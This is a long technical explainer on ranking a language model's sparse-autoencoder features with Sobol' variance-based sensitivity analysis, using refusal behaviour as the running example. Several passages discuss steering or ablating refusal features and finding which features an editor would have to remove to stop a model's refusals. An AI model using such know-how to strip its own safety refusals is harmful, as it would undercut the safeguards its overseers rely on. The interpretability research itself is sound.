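# Ranking a model's internal features by their influence on behaviour with variance-based sensitivity analysis

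## Internal features, ablation and sensitivity analysis

Variance-based sensitivity analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much each input of a system contributes to variation in its output. The analyst randomly varies many inputs at once, runs the system under each setting, and divides the variance of the results among the inputs and their combinations. Engineers and environmental scientists use it on computer simulations with many uncertain inputs. It also works on a neural network if the analyst treats the network's internal components as the inputs. In a language model, the components of most interest are features, which are directions in the model's internal state that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a language, a landmark or the act of declining a request.

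A chat model, which is a language model trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions, refuses some requests and answers others. To find which of its features most influence whether it refuses, researchers usually remove one feature at a time and record what changes. Variance-based analysis might give a better ranking, because features can compensate for each other's removal or have an effect only in combination, but it needs far more runs of the model.

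### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, at every token position. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Most work on features uses activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to.

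The individual numbers are hard to interpret because neurons are active for many unrelated features, not for one each as early researchers had hoped (Google DeepMind, 2024). The working hypothesis now is that a feature is a direction, a pattern across the whole list of numbers, and that a model fits in more features than it has dimensions by making their directions almost perpendicular. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this hypothesis to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

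They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features. It has two steps. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

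Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token, $d_i$ is its direction, which stays fixed after training, and $M$ is the number of features in the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets weak responses to zero. Training penalises the gap between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. It also limits the number of active features, either with a second penalty or by keeping only the $k$ strongest.

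SAEs reconstruct a model's activations only approximately. Those trained by Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. A ranking of SAE features therefore covers only what the dictionary contains, and it may miss part of what produces refusals.

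SAE dictionaries are large, and public releases now cover many models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, including the chat versions. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen models, six of them base versions from before chat training. The SAEs from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are more useful for studying refusal because they were trained on the chat versions of Qwen3.

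| Release | Language models | Features per dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1M, 4M, 34M | under 300 on average |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B parameters | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 (target) |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B parameters | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B parameters | 16K, 65K | 80 or 160 (target) |

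These counts are per dictionary, and a dictionary usually covers one layer. With 32K features at each of its 28 layers, Qwen3-1.7B has about 900,000 candidates. On the download page for its *Gemma Scope 2* chat-model dictionaries, Google recommends the versions with 64K or 256K features over the million-feature version. In the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the features did not fire at all across a sample of ten million tokens.

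### Removing and amplifying a feature

The first basic intervention is ablation, or removal. The experimenter stops the model at a chosen layer, subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation, and lets the run continue. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives the rule for a set $S$ of features:

$$\tilde{h}=h-\sum_{i\in S} f_i\,d_i$$

where $h$ is the original activation. Everything else in $h$ stays in place, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Some researchers do it differently. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, replace the activation with its SAE reconstruction and remove the feature from that, so their baseline is a model already running on the reconstruction. Under either version, removing a feature with zero strength on a token changes nothing at that token.

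The second is steering. The experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,d$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Unlike ablation, steering can introduce a feature where the model had not activated it. Clamping is a similar method that holds the feature's strength at a fixed value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. In a more practical example from the Qwen Team, suppressing one Chinese-language feature stopped a model from drifting into Chinese while answering in English.

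Ablation and steering give different kinds of evidence. If ablating a feature makes refusals disappear, the model was relying on that feature in some way. Steering shows that a feature can cause refusals if amplifying it makes them appear, but the model may ordinarily refuse through some other mechanism.

He and colleagues used steering in their refusal experiment. They first chose a layer by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then ran a single example of a refused hacking request through the SAE, kept the features that were active on at least five tokens, and tested each one. The most effective was feature 10661 at layer 18 in Qwen3-1.7B and feature 6848 at layer 19 in Qwen3-4B. This is a sensible way to find a feature that can steer refusal, but it gives weaker evidence about which features drive refusals in normal use, because the candidates all came from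 one conversation and were tested by amplification.

### Scoring a behaviour with one number

To compare features, the analyst has to reduce each run of the model to one number, the behaviour measure. In a simple measure used by He and colleagues, a response scores 1 if it contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate is the average score over a set of prompts.

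On XSTest, a set of prompts designed to detect exaggerated caution, Qwen3-4B refused 68.5% of unsafe requests without intervention. Steering with feature 6848 raised this to 95%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 3.2% to 51.6%, so the feature seems to increase refusal in general and to be only partly linked to harm. On another dataset, WildGuard, steering raised refusals of unsafe requests less, from 40.5% to 54.9%.

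In the control condition, steering with a random feature cut the refusal rate on unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%. He and colleagues attribute this to general disruption of the model. That is plausible, but it means that a large change in the score does not by itself show that a feature is related to refusal, because phrase matching does not distinguish compliant answers from incoherent ones.

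The choice of prompts to average over can also change the ranking. Le Bail and colleagues ablate features of text classifiers one at a time and measure, among other things, how often the predicted label flips. They report each result over all inputs and over only the inputs where the feature is active. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs and ablating it always flips the label, its flip rate is 1% over all inputs and 100% over the inputs where it is active. Many SAE features are this rare, so a feature for one unusual kind of dangerous request could rank near the bottom by average effect over all prompts.

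### Changing one input or all of them

People used sensitivity analysis for a similar ranking problem long before anyone trained an SAE. For example, a simulation of river flooding has inputs such as rainfall, how fast the soil absorbs water and how rough the riverbed is, none of which the modeller knows exactly. She wants to know which input's uncertainty most affects the predicted peak flow, perhaps to decide which inputs to spend money measuring better, or which she can safely fix at a standard value.

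The simple approach is to set every input to its best estimate, then change one input at a time, recording the result and restoring the input before changing the next. Any change in the output must come from the input that changed, all the effects share one reference point, and if the simulation crashes, the modeller knows which change caused it. Ablating one SAE feature at a time follows the same plan, with the model's normal run as the starting point. Researchers can also use this approach at large scale. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports an analysis of 3.9 million features across six models based on zero-ablation, which means setting a feature's strength to zero.

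Changing one input at a time from a fixed starting point leaves most combinations of settings untested. Soil absorption may matter little in average rain but a great deal in a storm, and a modeller who never changes both together will not find this out. The unexplored share grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input has a range, the points reached by single changes span at most 1/6 of the space of possible settings for three inputs and 1/120 for five. If features are either present or removed, a token with 80 active features allows $2^{80}$ combinations, about $10^{24}$, and one-at-a-time ablation tests 81 of them.

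A global analysis samples from the whole input space instead. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws values for all the inputs together and runs the simulation. She then calculates how much of the variance in peak flow comes from rainfall alone, from soil alone, and from the two in combination.

An invented example shows why this could matter for refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two features, A and B, is present, and both normally are. Removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal, so one-at-a-time ablation gives both a score of zero, even though removing both would end the refusals. If each feature is instead kept or removed independently at random with equal probability, the model always refuses when A is present and refuses half the time when A is absent. This difference shows A's influence,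 and the same is true for B.

The advantage depends entirely on such interactions. If the effects of removing features added up, and each feature were equally likely to be removed, the two methods would rank the features in the same order, and the extra runs would only confirm that the effects add up.

The variance-based method comes from Ilya Sobol', a mathematician born in Panevėžys, Lithuania, in 1926. He spent much of his career at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, where he worked on computations for the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. From 1958 he studied pseudo-random numbers and later the evenly spread Sobol' sequences, which let a computer estimate averages over many variables with fewer samples. He published his sensitivity indices in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. He died in Moscow on 9 December 2025. In their tribute, *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*,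 Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) call his framework a cornerstone of the Earth, environmental and hydrological sciences and argue that its principles are increasingly relevant to explaining AI systems.

The method applies less directly to AI features than to the flood model. There, the distribution over rainfall represents what the modeller does not know about the weather. There is no such uncertainty about the strength of feature 10661 on a given prompt, because the SAE computes it. The analyst therefore has to invent a rule for switching features on and off, and each feature's share of the variance depends on that rule.

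### What researchers have ranked so far

Sobol' indices have been used inside neural networks before, mostly on objects other than SAE features. *CRAFT* (2022) used them to rank concepts in image classifiers, and *COCKATIEL* (2023) did the same for text classifiers. *FACE* (2025) also applied them to image concepts, choosing them over TCAV, an older concept-scoring method, on the grounds that they estimate importance better. For language models, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, computed Sobol-style indices for the attention and feed-forward (MLP) components of each layer. Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately. They intervened on the output of only one component per run.

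Two further studies from autumn 2026 come close to ranking a model's internal features with variance-based sensitivity analysis. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies functional ANOVA, the decomposition into separate and joint effects that underlies Sobol' indices, to a language model's activations. However, it varies concepts in the prompt, so it shows how the model represents their combinations and does not rank features. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) varies SAE features. For each prompt, it takes the $K$ most strongly active features, removes some of them, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It varies many features together, as a global analysis does, but only within a short list chosen separately for each prompt.

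As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed Sobol' indices for a whole SAE dictionary of a language model. The open-source library Interpreto (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025, *Interpreto*) offers Sobol' indices for the words of a prompt, but for SAE features and other internal concepts it offers only scores based on gradients, the local slope of the output. The developers list a link between the two parts as planned.

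One reason is probably the amount of computation required. The standard sampling design needs $N(d+2)$ runs for $d$ inputs, where $N$ is often in the hundreds or thousands. For a dictionary of 65,536 features and $N=1{,}000$, that is about 65.5 million runs of the language model on a single prompt. Removing the same features one at a time takes 65,537 runs, including the unmodified one, and most of these are unnecessary because the removed feature is inactive throughout the prompt.

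## How output variance is divided among features

An analyst can treat a language model on a fixed prompt as a function of its features. She chooses $d$ features and gives each a switch $X_i$, equal to 1 when she leaves the feature in place and 0 when she removes it. Each setting of the switches produces one value of the behaviour measure, $Y=f(X_1,\dots,X_d)$. If she sets the switches at random, $Y$ varies from run to run, and the analysis divides that variance among the features. The general formulas also apply if she scales features by random amounts instead of switching them on and off. They assume that she chooses each feature's setting independently of the others, even if the features tend to be active together in ordinary text.

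### Separate and joint effects

The method descends from analysis of variance (ANOVA), which statisticians developed for farm trials. *Sobol' Indices*, an introductory lecture (Owen, 2016), uses invented yields for four potato varieties grown with three fertilisers. The average yield is 123.0 kg. The third fertiliser adds 19.4 kg on average across the varieties, and the third variety yields 17.6 kg less than average across the fertilisers. Adding both effects to the mean predicts 124.8 kg for that pairing, but its yield in the example is 111.9 kg. The 12.9 kg shortfall is the interaction between that fertiliser and that variety.

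The same bookkeeping works for a function of any number of inputs:

$$f(X)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(X_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(X_i,X_j)+\dots+f_{12\dots d}(X_1,\dots,X_d)$$

The terms are built up from averages:

$$f_0=E[Y],\qquad f_i=E[Y\mid X_i]-f_0,\qquad f_{ij}=E[Y\mid X_i,X_j]-f_i-f_j-f_0$$

Here $E[Y\mid X_i]$ is the output averaged over all settings of the other features, with feature $i$ fixed at $X_i$. The term for a group of three features is the average output with those three fixed, minus every term for a smaller group among them. Terms for larger groups are defined the same way, up to the full set. The sum is exact for any function with finite variance, because the last term equals the output minus all the other terms.

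The variance splits in the same way because each term averages to zero over any one of its own features. Take two different terms, such as $f_A$ and $f_{AB}$. At least one feature, here B, appears in only one of them. Averaging their product over B while everything else stays fixed gives zero, so the two terms have no covariance. When the analyst squares the whole sum and averages it, only the squares of the individual terms survive:

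$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sum_i V_i+\sum_{i<j}V_{ij}+\dots+V_{12\dots d}$$

where $V_i$ is the variance of $f_i$, $V_{ij}$ is the variance of $f_{ij}$, and so on. This is the step that needs independent switches. With dependent inputs it is still possible to compute the usual indices, but *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) cautions that they lose their interpretation as shares.

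Dividing every term by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the Sobol' indices $S_i$, $S_{ij}$ and so on, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition in 1948, and Sobol' derived it independently in 1969. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (2001), Sobol' describes the indices as more or less evident and identifies the breakthrough as an algorithm that estimates them from values of the function alone. This matters for a language model because nobody can write down $f$ and integrate it.

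### First-order and total indices

A full decomposition has too many terms to report. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) point out in *sensobol* that ten inputs give 1,023 indices, 45 of them for pairs. An SAE might have 80 features active on a single token, which would give 3,160 pairs, plus all the larger groups. Analysts therefore usually compute two numbers per feature.

The first-order index is the share of variance that a feature explains by itself:

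$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes an input's first-order sensitivity index as the fraction by which the output variance would fall, on average, if that input were fixed.

The total index, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli proposed in 1996, adds every interaction in which the feature takes part:

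$$T_i=\sum_{u\,\ni\, i}S_u=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The sum runs over all groups $u$ that contain feature $i$, and $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the features except $i$. $T_i$ is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if one knew the state of every other feature. With three features, $T_1=S_1+S_{12}+S_{13}+S_{123}$.

A feature's total index is never smaller than its first-order index, and the gap between them is the share of variance from its interactions. The first-order indices sum to at most 1, while the total indices sum to at least 1 because an interaction between two features counts once for each of them. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), the total indices sum to exactly 1 only if the function is purely additive, that is, has no interactions. Owen uses the sum of the total indices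 as a measure called the mean dimension, which is the average number of features per term, weighted by each term's variance. He estimated a mean dimension of 1.0052 for one function of 500 inputs, so that function is very nearly additive.

The two indices suit different decisions. Puy and colleagues associate the first-order index with choosing which input's value to determine first, and the total index with finding inputs that can safely be held constant. Discarding features from a candidate list is like holding inputs constant, so a low first-order index is not enough to justify it. Sobol' gives the example of two chemical elements that have little effect separately but a large one through the compounds they form. He also proves that if an analyst freezes a group of inputs at randomly chosen values, the resulting error, as a share of the variance, has at least an even chance of being less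 than three times the group's total index.

### A worked example

Take the earlier example of two features, A and B, either of which is enough for a refusal, and add a third, C. The first two contribute 1 point to a refusal score if at least one of them is present, and C contributes another half point:

$$Y=(A\text{ or }B)+0.5\,C$$

In the normal run, features A, B and C are all present and the score is 1.5. Removing A or B alone leaves the score at 1.5, and removing C alone lowers it to 1.0. One-at-a-time ablation ranks C first, with an effect of 0.5, and gives A and B effects of 0.

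Now let each feature be on or off with probability 1/2, independently. The "A or B" part equals 1 in three of the four equally likely cases, so its mean is 0.75. With A on it is always 1, and with A off it averages 0.5. The separate effect of A is therefore +0.25 when A is on and −0.25 when A is off, and B's is the same. The interaction is whatever these do not account for:

| A | B | A or B | Mean | Effect of A | Effect of B | Interaction |
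|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| off | off | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

C contributes 0.25 on average, and its separate effect is also +0.25 or −0.25. All four non-constant terms (A, B, C and the A–B interaction) equal +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 1/16. The total variance is 4/16, or 1/4, and each term accounts for a quarter of it.

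The first-order indices of A, B and C are all 0.25. The total indices of A and B are 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because both include their interaction, while C's is 0.25. The total indices therefore sum to 1.25. Ranking the features by total index gives the reverse of the ranking by ablation.

The first-order and total indices differ as much as they can under an exclusive-or rule, where the output is 1 if exactly one of A and B is present. Whether A is on or off, the output averages 0.5 over the states of B, so A explains no variance by itself, and neither does B. All the variance comes from their interaction, so both features have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. Something similar would happen in a language model if a feature raised refusals in one context and lowered them equally in another. An analyst who ranked features by first-order index alone would discard both A and B, but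 ordinary ablation would detect them, since removing either one when both are present changes the output from 0 to 1.

### Redrawing one feature at a time

The total index has a second formula, which is easier to compute and shows more clearly how the method relates to ablation. Take a random state $X$ of all the features, and let $X^{(i)}$ be the same state with feature $i$ alone drawn again from its distribution. Then

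$$T_i=\frac{E\Big[\big(f(X)-f(X^{(i)})\big)^2\Big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. With all the other features fixed, $f(X)$ and $f(X^{(i)})$ are two such draws, so their expected squared difference is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})$. Averaging this over the states of the other features and dividing by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the total index defined above.

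Most users know the formula as Jansen's, after a 1999 paper. Lo Piano and colleagues name it after Šaltenis, who had published it with Dzemyda in Russian in 1982. *FACE*, the study that ranked concepts in image classifiers, uses the formula. So does *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021), to find which regions of an image matter to a classifier.

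Each comparison in the formula changes one feature, as ablation does. The method is global because the comparisons start from random states of the other features. Lo Piano and colleagues note that it resembles the older method of Morris, which also changes one input at a time from scattered starting points.

For features that are simply on or off, the link is closer still. Let $\Delta_i$ be the output with feature $i$ present minus the output with it removed, for some given state of the others. If every feature is on with probability 1/2, a redraw changes the switch half of the time, and the two indices become

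$$T_i=\frac{E[\Delta_i^2]}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad S_i=\frac{(E[\Delta_i])^2}{4\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The total index is the average squared ablation effect, $\Delta_i^2$, divided by $4\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and the first-order index is the square of the average effect divided by the same quantity. In the worked example, $4\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)=1$. Removing A lowers the output by 1 point when B is off and has no effect when B is on. The average effect is therefore 0.5, which gives a first-order index of 0.25, and the average squared effect is 0.5, which is the total index. The gap between the indices is proportional to the variance of $\Delta_i$, which measures how much the effect of removing the feature varies with the state of the others.

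One-at-a-time ablation from the normal run measures $\Delta_i$ once, with every other feature on. In that state, removing A has no effect, which correctly shows that the model doesn't need A to refuse this prompt. But an analyst who wants to stop the refusals needs to know about both A and B, and ablation misses both. The total index detects them because it averages over states in which the other features are often missing. A language model rarely or never enters many of those states by itself, so how far to trust the average depends on how the analyst chooses the states.

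### Starting from the other end

Redundancy of the "A or B" type can easily arise in a network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) shows that it takes only one ReLU, a common network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ equals 1 if $x$ or $y$ is 1, and 0 if neither is. In a toy transformer built this way, none of the three search methods tested found both inputs. One of them, ACDC, tries removing connections one at a time. It discarded the first input it tried, because the second alone gave the same output, and then had to keep the second.

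A remedy that takes less computation than a variance-based analysis is to run ablation backwards, starting with every feature removed and restoring one at a time. In the worked example, restoring A alone raises the score from 0 to 1, restoring B alone does the same, and restoring C alone raises it to 0.5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that removal finds both inputs of an "and" rule but misses those of an "or" rule, while restoration does the opposite. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a similar result for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that carry out a task. They combine the two directions to tell "and", "or" and additive connections apart. They start restoration from a run on an altered prompt rather than from a model with its parts deleted. This is probably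 wise, since a language model with every candidate feature removed may produce nothing coherent to improve on.

Two sweeps of this kind take about twice as much compute as one, far less than a variance-based analysis. However, they only test changes from the two extreme states, so they miss some rules. Suppose a model refuses if at least two of three features are present. Removing one feature from the normal run leaves two, so the model still refuses. Restoring one feature to an empty state gives only one, so the model still doesn't refuse. All three features score zero in both sweeps, although their total indices are 0.5 each. The table compares the scores of feature A under five rules, with every feature on or off with probability 1/2.

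| Output is 1 if (or equals) | Change on removing A, all others on | Change on restoring A, all others off | First-order index of A | Total index of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| exactly one of A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| at least two of A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A + B (additive) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An analyst should compare a variance-based ranking with removal and restoration together. Outperforming removal alone is weak evidence of the ranking's value, because a restoration sweep also takes little compute and might have found the same features.

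Fel and colleagues describe the first-order index as an approximation to occlusion, which removes one part of an image at a time. This is true for additive functions but not in general. Under the "A or B" rule, occlusion from the full image gives A a score of zero, whereas its first-order index is 1/3. Their example of an interaction is an image of cats in which the ear tufts affect the classifier's output only if an eye is also visible. This is closer to an "and" rule, so removing the tufts from the intact image would reveal their effect.

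The choice of starting states also affects how to read the results of Guo and colleagues, who intervened on one component of a language model per run. They use the squared-change formula, but their starting states are normal runs on 500 different prompts. For each prompt, they replace one component's output with its output on a similar prompt. They then divide the average squared change by twice the variance of the normal outputs across prompts. Because the other components are always intact during the swap, two components that backed each other up on every prompt would both score low, as they do under ordinary ablation.

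Even so, the first MLP in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, ranked first of 24 components on a factual recall task, whereas three standard methods placed it ninth, eleventh and thirteenth. When Guo and colleagues set the component's output to zero and kept the same formula, its score fell by more than half. Inserting wrong information did more damage than removing the output, which appears to explain much of the change in rank, so the change is not evidence for varying features jointly. Unlike a true total index, their score can exceed 1, which they treat as a warning that the intervention has gone off-manifold, meaning that it has created activation states unlike any the model produces on ordinary inputs.

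### What the indices leave out

In the table, "A or B" and "A and B" have identical indices. Swapping on and off turns one rule into the negative of the other, up to a constant, and this doesn't change any variance when both states are equally likely. The indices differ if the keep probability is not 1/2. Someone editing the model to stop the refusals can remove either feature under the "and" rule, but must remove both under the "or" rule. The indices show that both features are important but not which rule applies, so a variance-based ranking should be accompanied by ordinary ablation results, which need only one extra run per feature.

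Squaring also discards the sign of an effect, so a feature that suppresses refusals gets the same score as an equally strong one that causes them. The analyst can recover the direction by averaging $\Delta_i$ itself over the existing runs. For an exclusive-or rule, however, that average is zero and the effect has no single direction.

A large gap between $T_i$ and $S_i$ shows that feature $i$ interacts with other features, but not which ones. In the worked example, the gap for A shows that A interacts with at least one other feature, but only the pair index $S_{AB}$ would show that it interacts with B.

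The indices are shares, so they sum to the same total whether the behaviour changes a lot or hardly at all. If random removals move a refusal rate only between 97% and 98%, some feature will still rank first, possibly with an index near 1. The ranking should therefore appear with the variance of $Y$, in the units of the behaviour measure, to show how much the behaviour changed. Puy and colleagues add that variance may be a poor summary of uncertainty if the output is highly skewed or has several peaks. A behaviour that appears in only a few feature states would have such a distribution.

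For an additive model, $Y=\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_iX_i$, removing feature $i$ changes the output by $|\beta_i|$, and the first-order and total indices both equal $\beta_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. If the analyst varies every feature in the same way, the indices therefore rank the features in the same order as ablation, and the extra runs needed to estimate them don't improve the ranking. The indices do differ in scale, since a feature with twice the effect gets four times the index. If the analyst varies the features differently, the order can change even though the model is the same. For example, a feature with an effect of 1 that is removed in 1% of runs contributes a variance of 0.0099, while a feature with an effect of 0.5 that is removed in half of the runs contributes 0.0625.

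Interactions do not always change the order in which inputs are ranked. Sobol' gives the example of a function with eight inputs, designed so that two are important and six are not. The two important inputs have first-order indices of 0.329 each, and the others have 0.021 each. These sum to 0.784, so interactions account for more than a fifth of the variance, and half of that share comes from the interaction between the two important inputs. Ranking by total index still gives the same order as ranking by first-order index.

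### Shapley effects

Shapley effects add up to 100% of the output variance, unlike total indices, which count each interaction several times. They apply a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are the features, and a group's earnings are the share of variance that the states of its features explain, including interactions within the group.

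In the worked example, A, B and C each explain 1/4 of the variance alone. A and B together explain 3/4, because their interaction explains another 1/4. C with either of the others explains 1/2, and all three explain everything. A's score is the average increase in the explained share when A is added, taken over every possible order of adding the three features one by one. In three of the six orders, A comes before B and the share rises by 1/4. In the other three, A comes after B and the share rises by 1/2, because adding A also adds the interaction. The average is 3/8. By symmetry B also scores 3/8, and C scores 1/4 because it adds the same amount in every order. The three scores sum to 1.

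With independent inputs there is a shortcut. Art Owen proved in 2014 that the Shapley effect is a sum of Sobol' indices in which the members of each group share its index equally:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i=\sum_{u\,\ni\, i}\frac{S_u}{|u|}$$

where $|u|$ is the number of features in group $u$. For A this is $1/4+\tfrac12\cdot 1/4=3/8$, as before. Owen and Prieur (2016), who restate the theorem in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, draw the consequence that a feature's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices. The first-order index gives it none of its interactions, and the total index gives it all of them in full.

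These bounds are useful because computing Shapley effects exactly requires the explained variance of every possible group of features, $2^d-1$ in all. If one feature's first-order index is larger than another's total index, its Shapley effect is also larger, so the analyst can rank the two without computing either effect. For the remaining cases, the analyst can use the sampling algorithm from Song, Nelson and Staum's *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, which introduced the term.

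Shapley effects can order features differently from total indices. Suppose one feature explains 30% of the variance alone, and the other 70% comes from a single interaction among three further features. The first feature scores 0.3 on both measures, while each of the other three has a total index of 0.7 but a Shapley effect of only about 0.23. The total index is the safer guide for deciding which features to discard. Sobol' proves that freezing an input at any value causes an error, as a share of the variance, at least as large as the input's total index, so freezing any one of the three would cause an error of at least 70%. Shapley effects are better suited to reporting how much of the variation each feature accounts for, because they add up to 100% of the variance.

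Shapley effects, which divide the output's variance, are easily confused with the Shapley values common in work on explaining AI models, which divide the output itself. To compute Shapley values, the analyst keeps a subset of features, called a coalition, active and removes the rest. The coalition's worth is the score the model then produces. In the worked example, this method divides the normal score of 1.5 equally, giving each feature 0.5, while Shapley effects rank A and B above the third feature. Shapley values also show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, which variance-based scores do not.

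Much of the interest in Shapley effects comes from problems with dependent inputs, where the Sobol' decomposition does not hold. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, show that with such inputs the effects remain non-negative and still sum to 1, although the Sobol' indices no longer bound them. However, each score then mixes a feature's interactions with its correlations, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* lists the inability to separate the two as a limitation. An analyst who wants to know whether features interact inside a model therefore has reason to set the switches independently, so that correlation between them cannot be mistaken for interaction.

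## Testing whether features interact enough to matter

A variance-based ranking improves on ablation only where features interact, so an analyst should first check for interactions on a small sample. Published results are mixed. Attention heads in language models often compensate for each other's removal, so removing them one at a time understates their importance. But removing several SAE features together at a single late layer usually has about the effect predicted from their average separate effects.

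### Components that cover for each other

A well-known failure of one-at-a-time ablation comes from GPT-2 small. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Three attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention layer, write the missing name to the output. Eight backup heads take over if those three are removed, so ablation can understate the influence of the original three.

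*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the backups work by the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right and wrong names. Removing all three main heads lowers this gap only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

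Later in 2023, *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, reported the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might have explained the resilience. Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual heads across ordinary training text and found self-repair in many later layers of several models, though it was imperfect and noisy. Self-repair can still be substantial. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits of the resulting drop, and backup components supplied 0.51 logits of that.

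Backups are hard to find by ordinary ablation. When Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup only 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then removed the three main heads, ablated every other head again, and ranked the heads by how much their effects had grown. This raised the figure to 94%. Repeating the procedure with other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, gave only 40%, so the improvement depends on which three heads are removed.

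The two sweeps together take about two runs per candidate and prompt, far fewer than a variance-based analysis, but the analyst must already know which components to remove first. The method also gave weaker results elsewhere. Growth in a head's effect agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate for a removed main component already oppose it in the intact model. On their account, removing the main component releases this opposition rather than switching on a backup. To test this, they changed the main component's signal in steps. If a part switched on only after damage, its response would stay flat and then rise, whereas standing opposition would give a straight line. On a true-or-false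 task in four models, 68 of 81 downstream directions fitted the straight line, with 52 opposing the main signal and 16 reinforcing it. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted the straight line, and all seven opposed the main signal.

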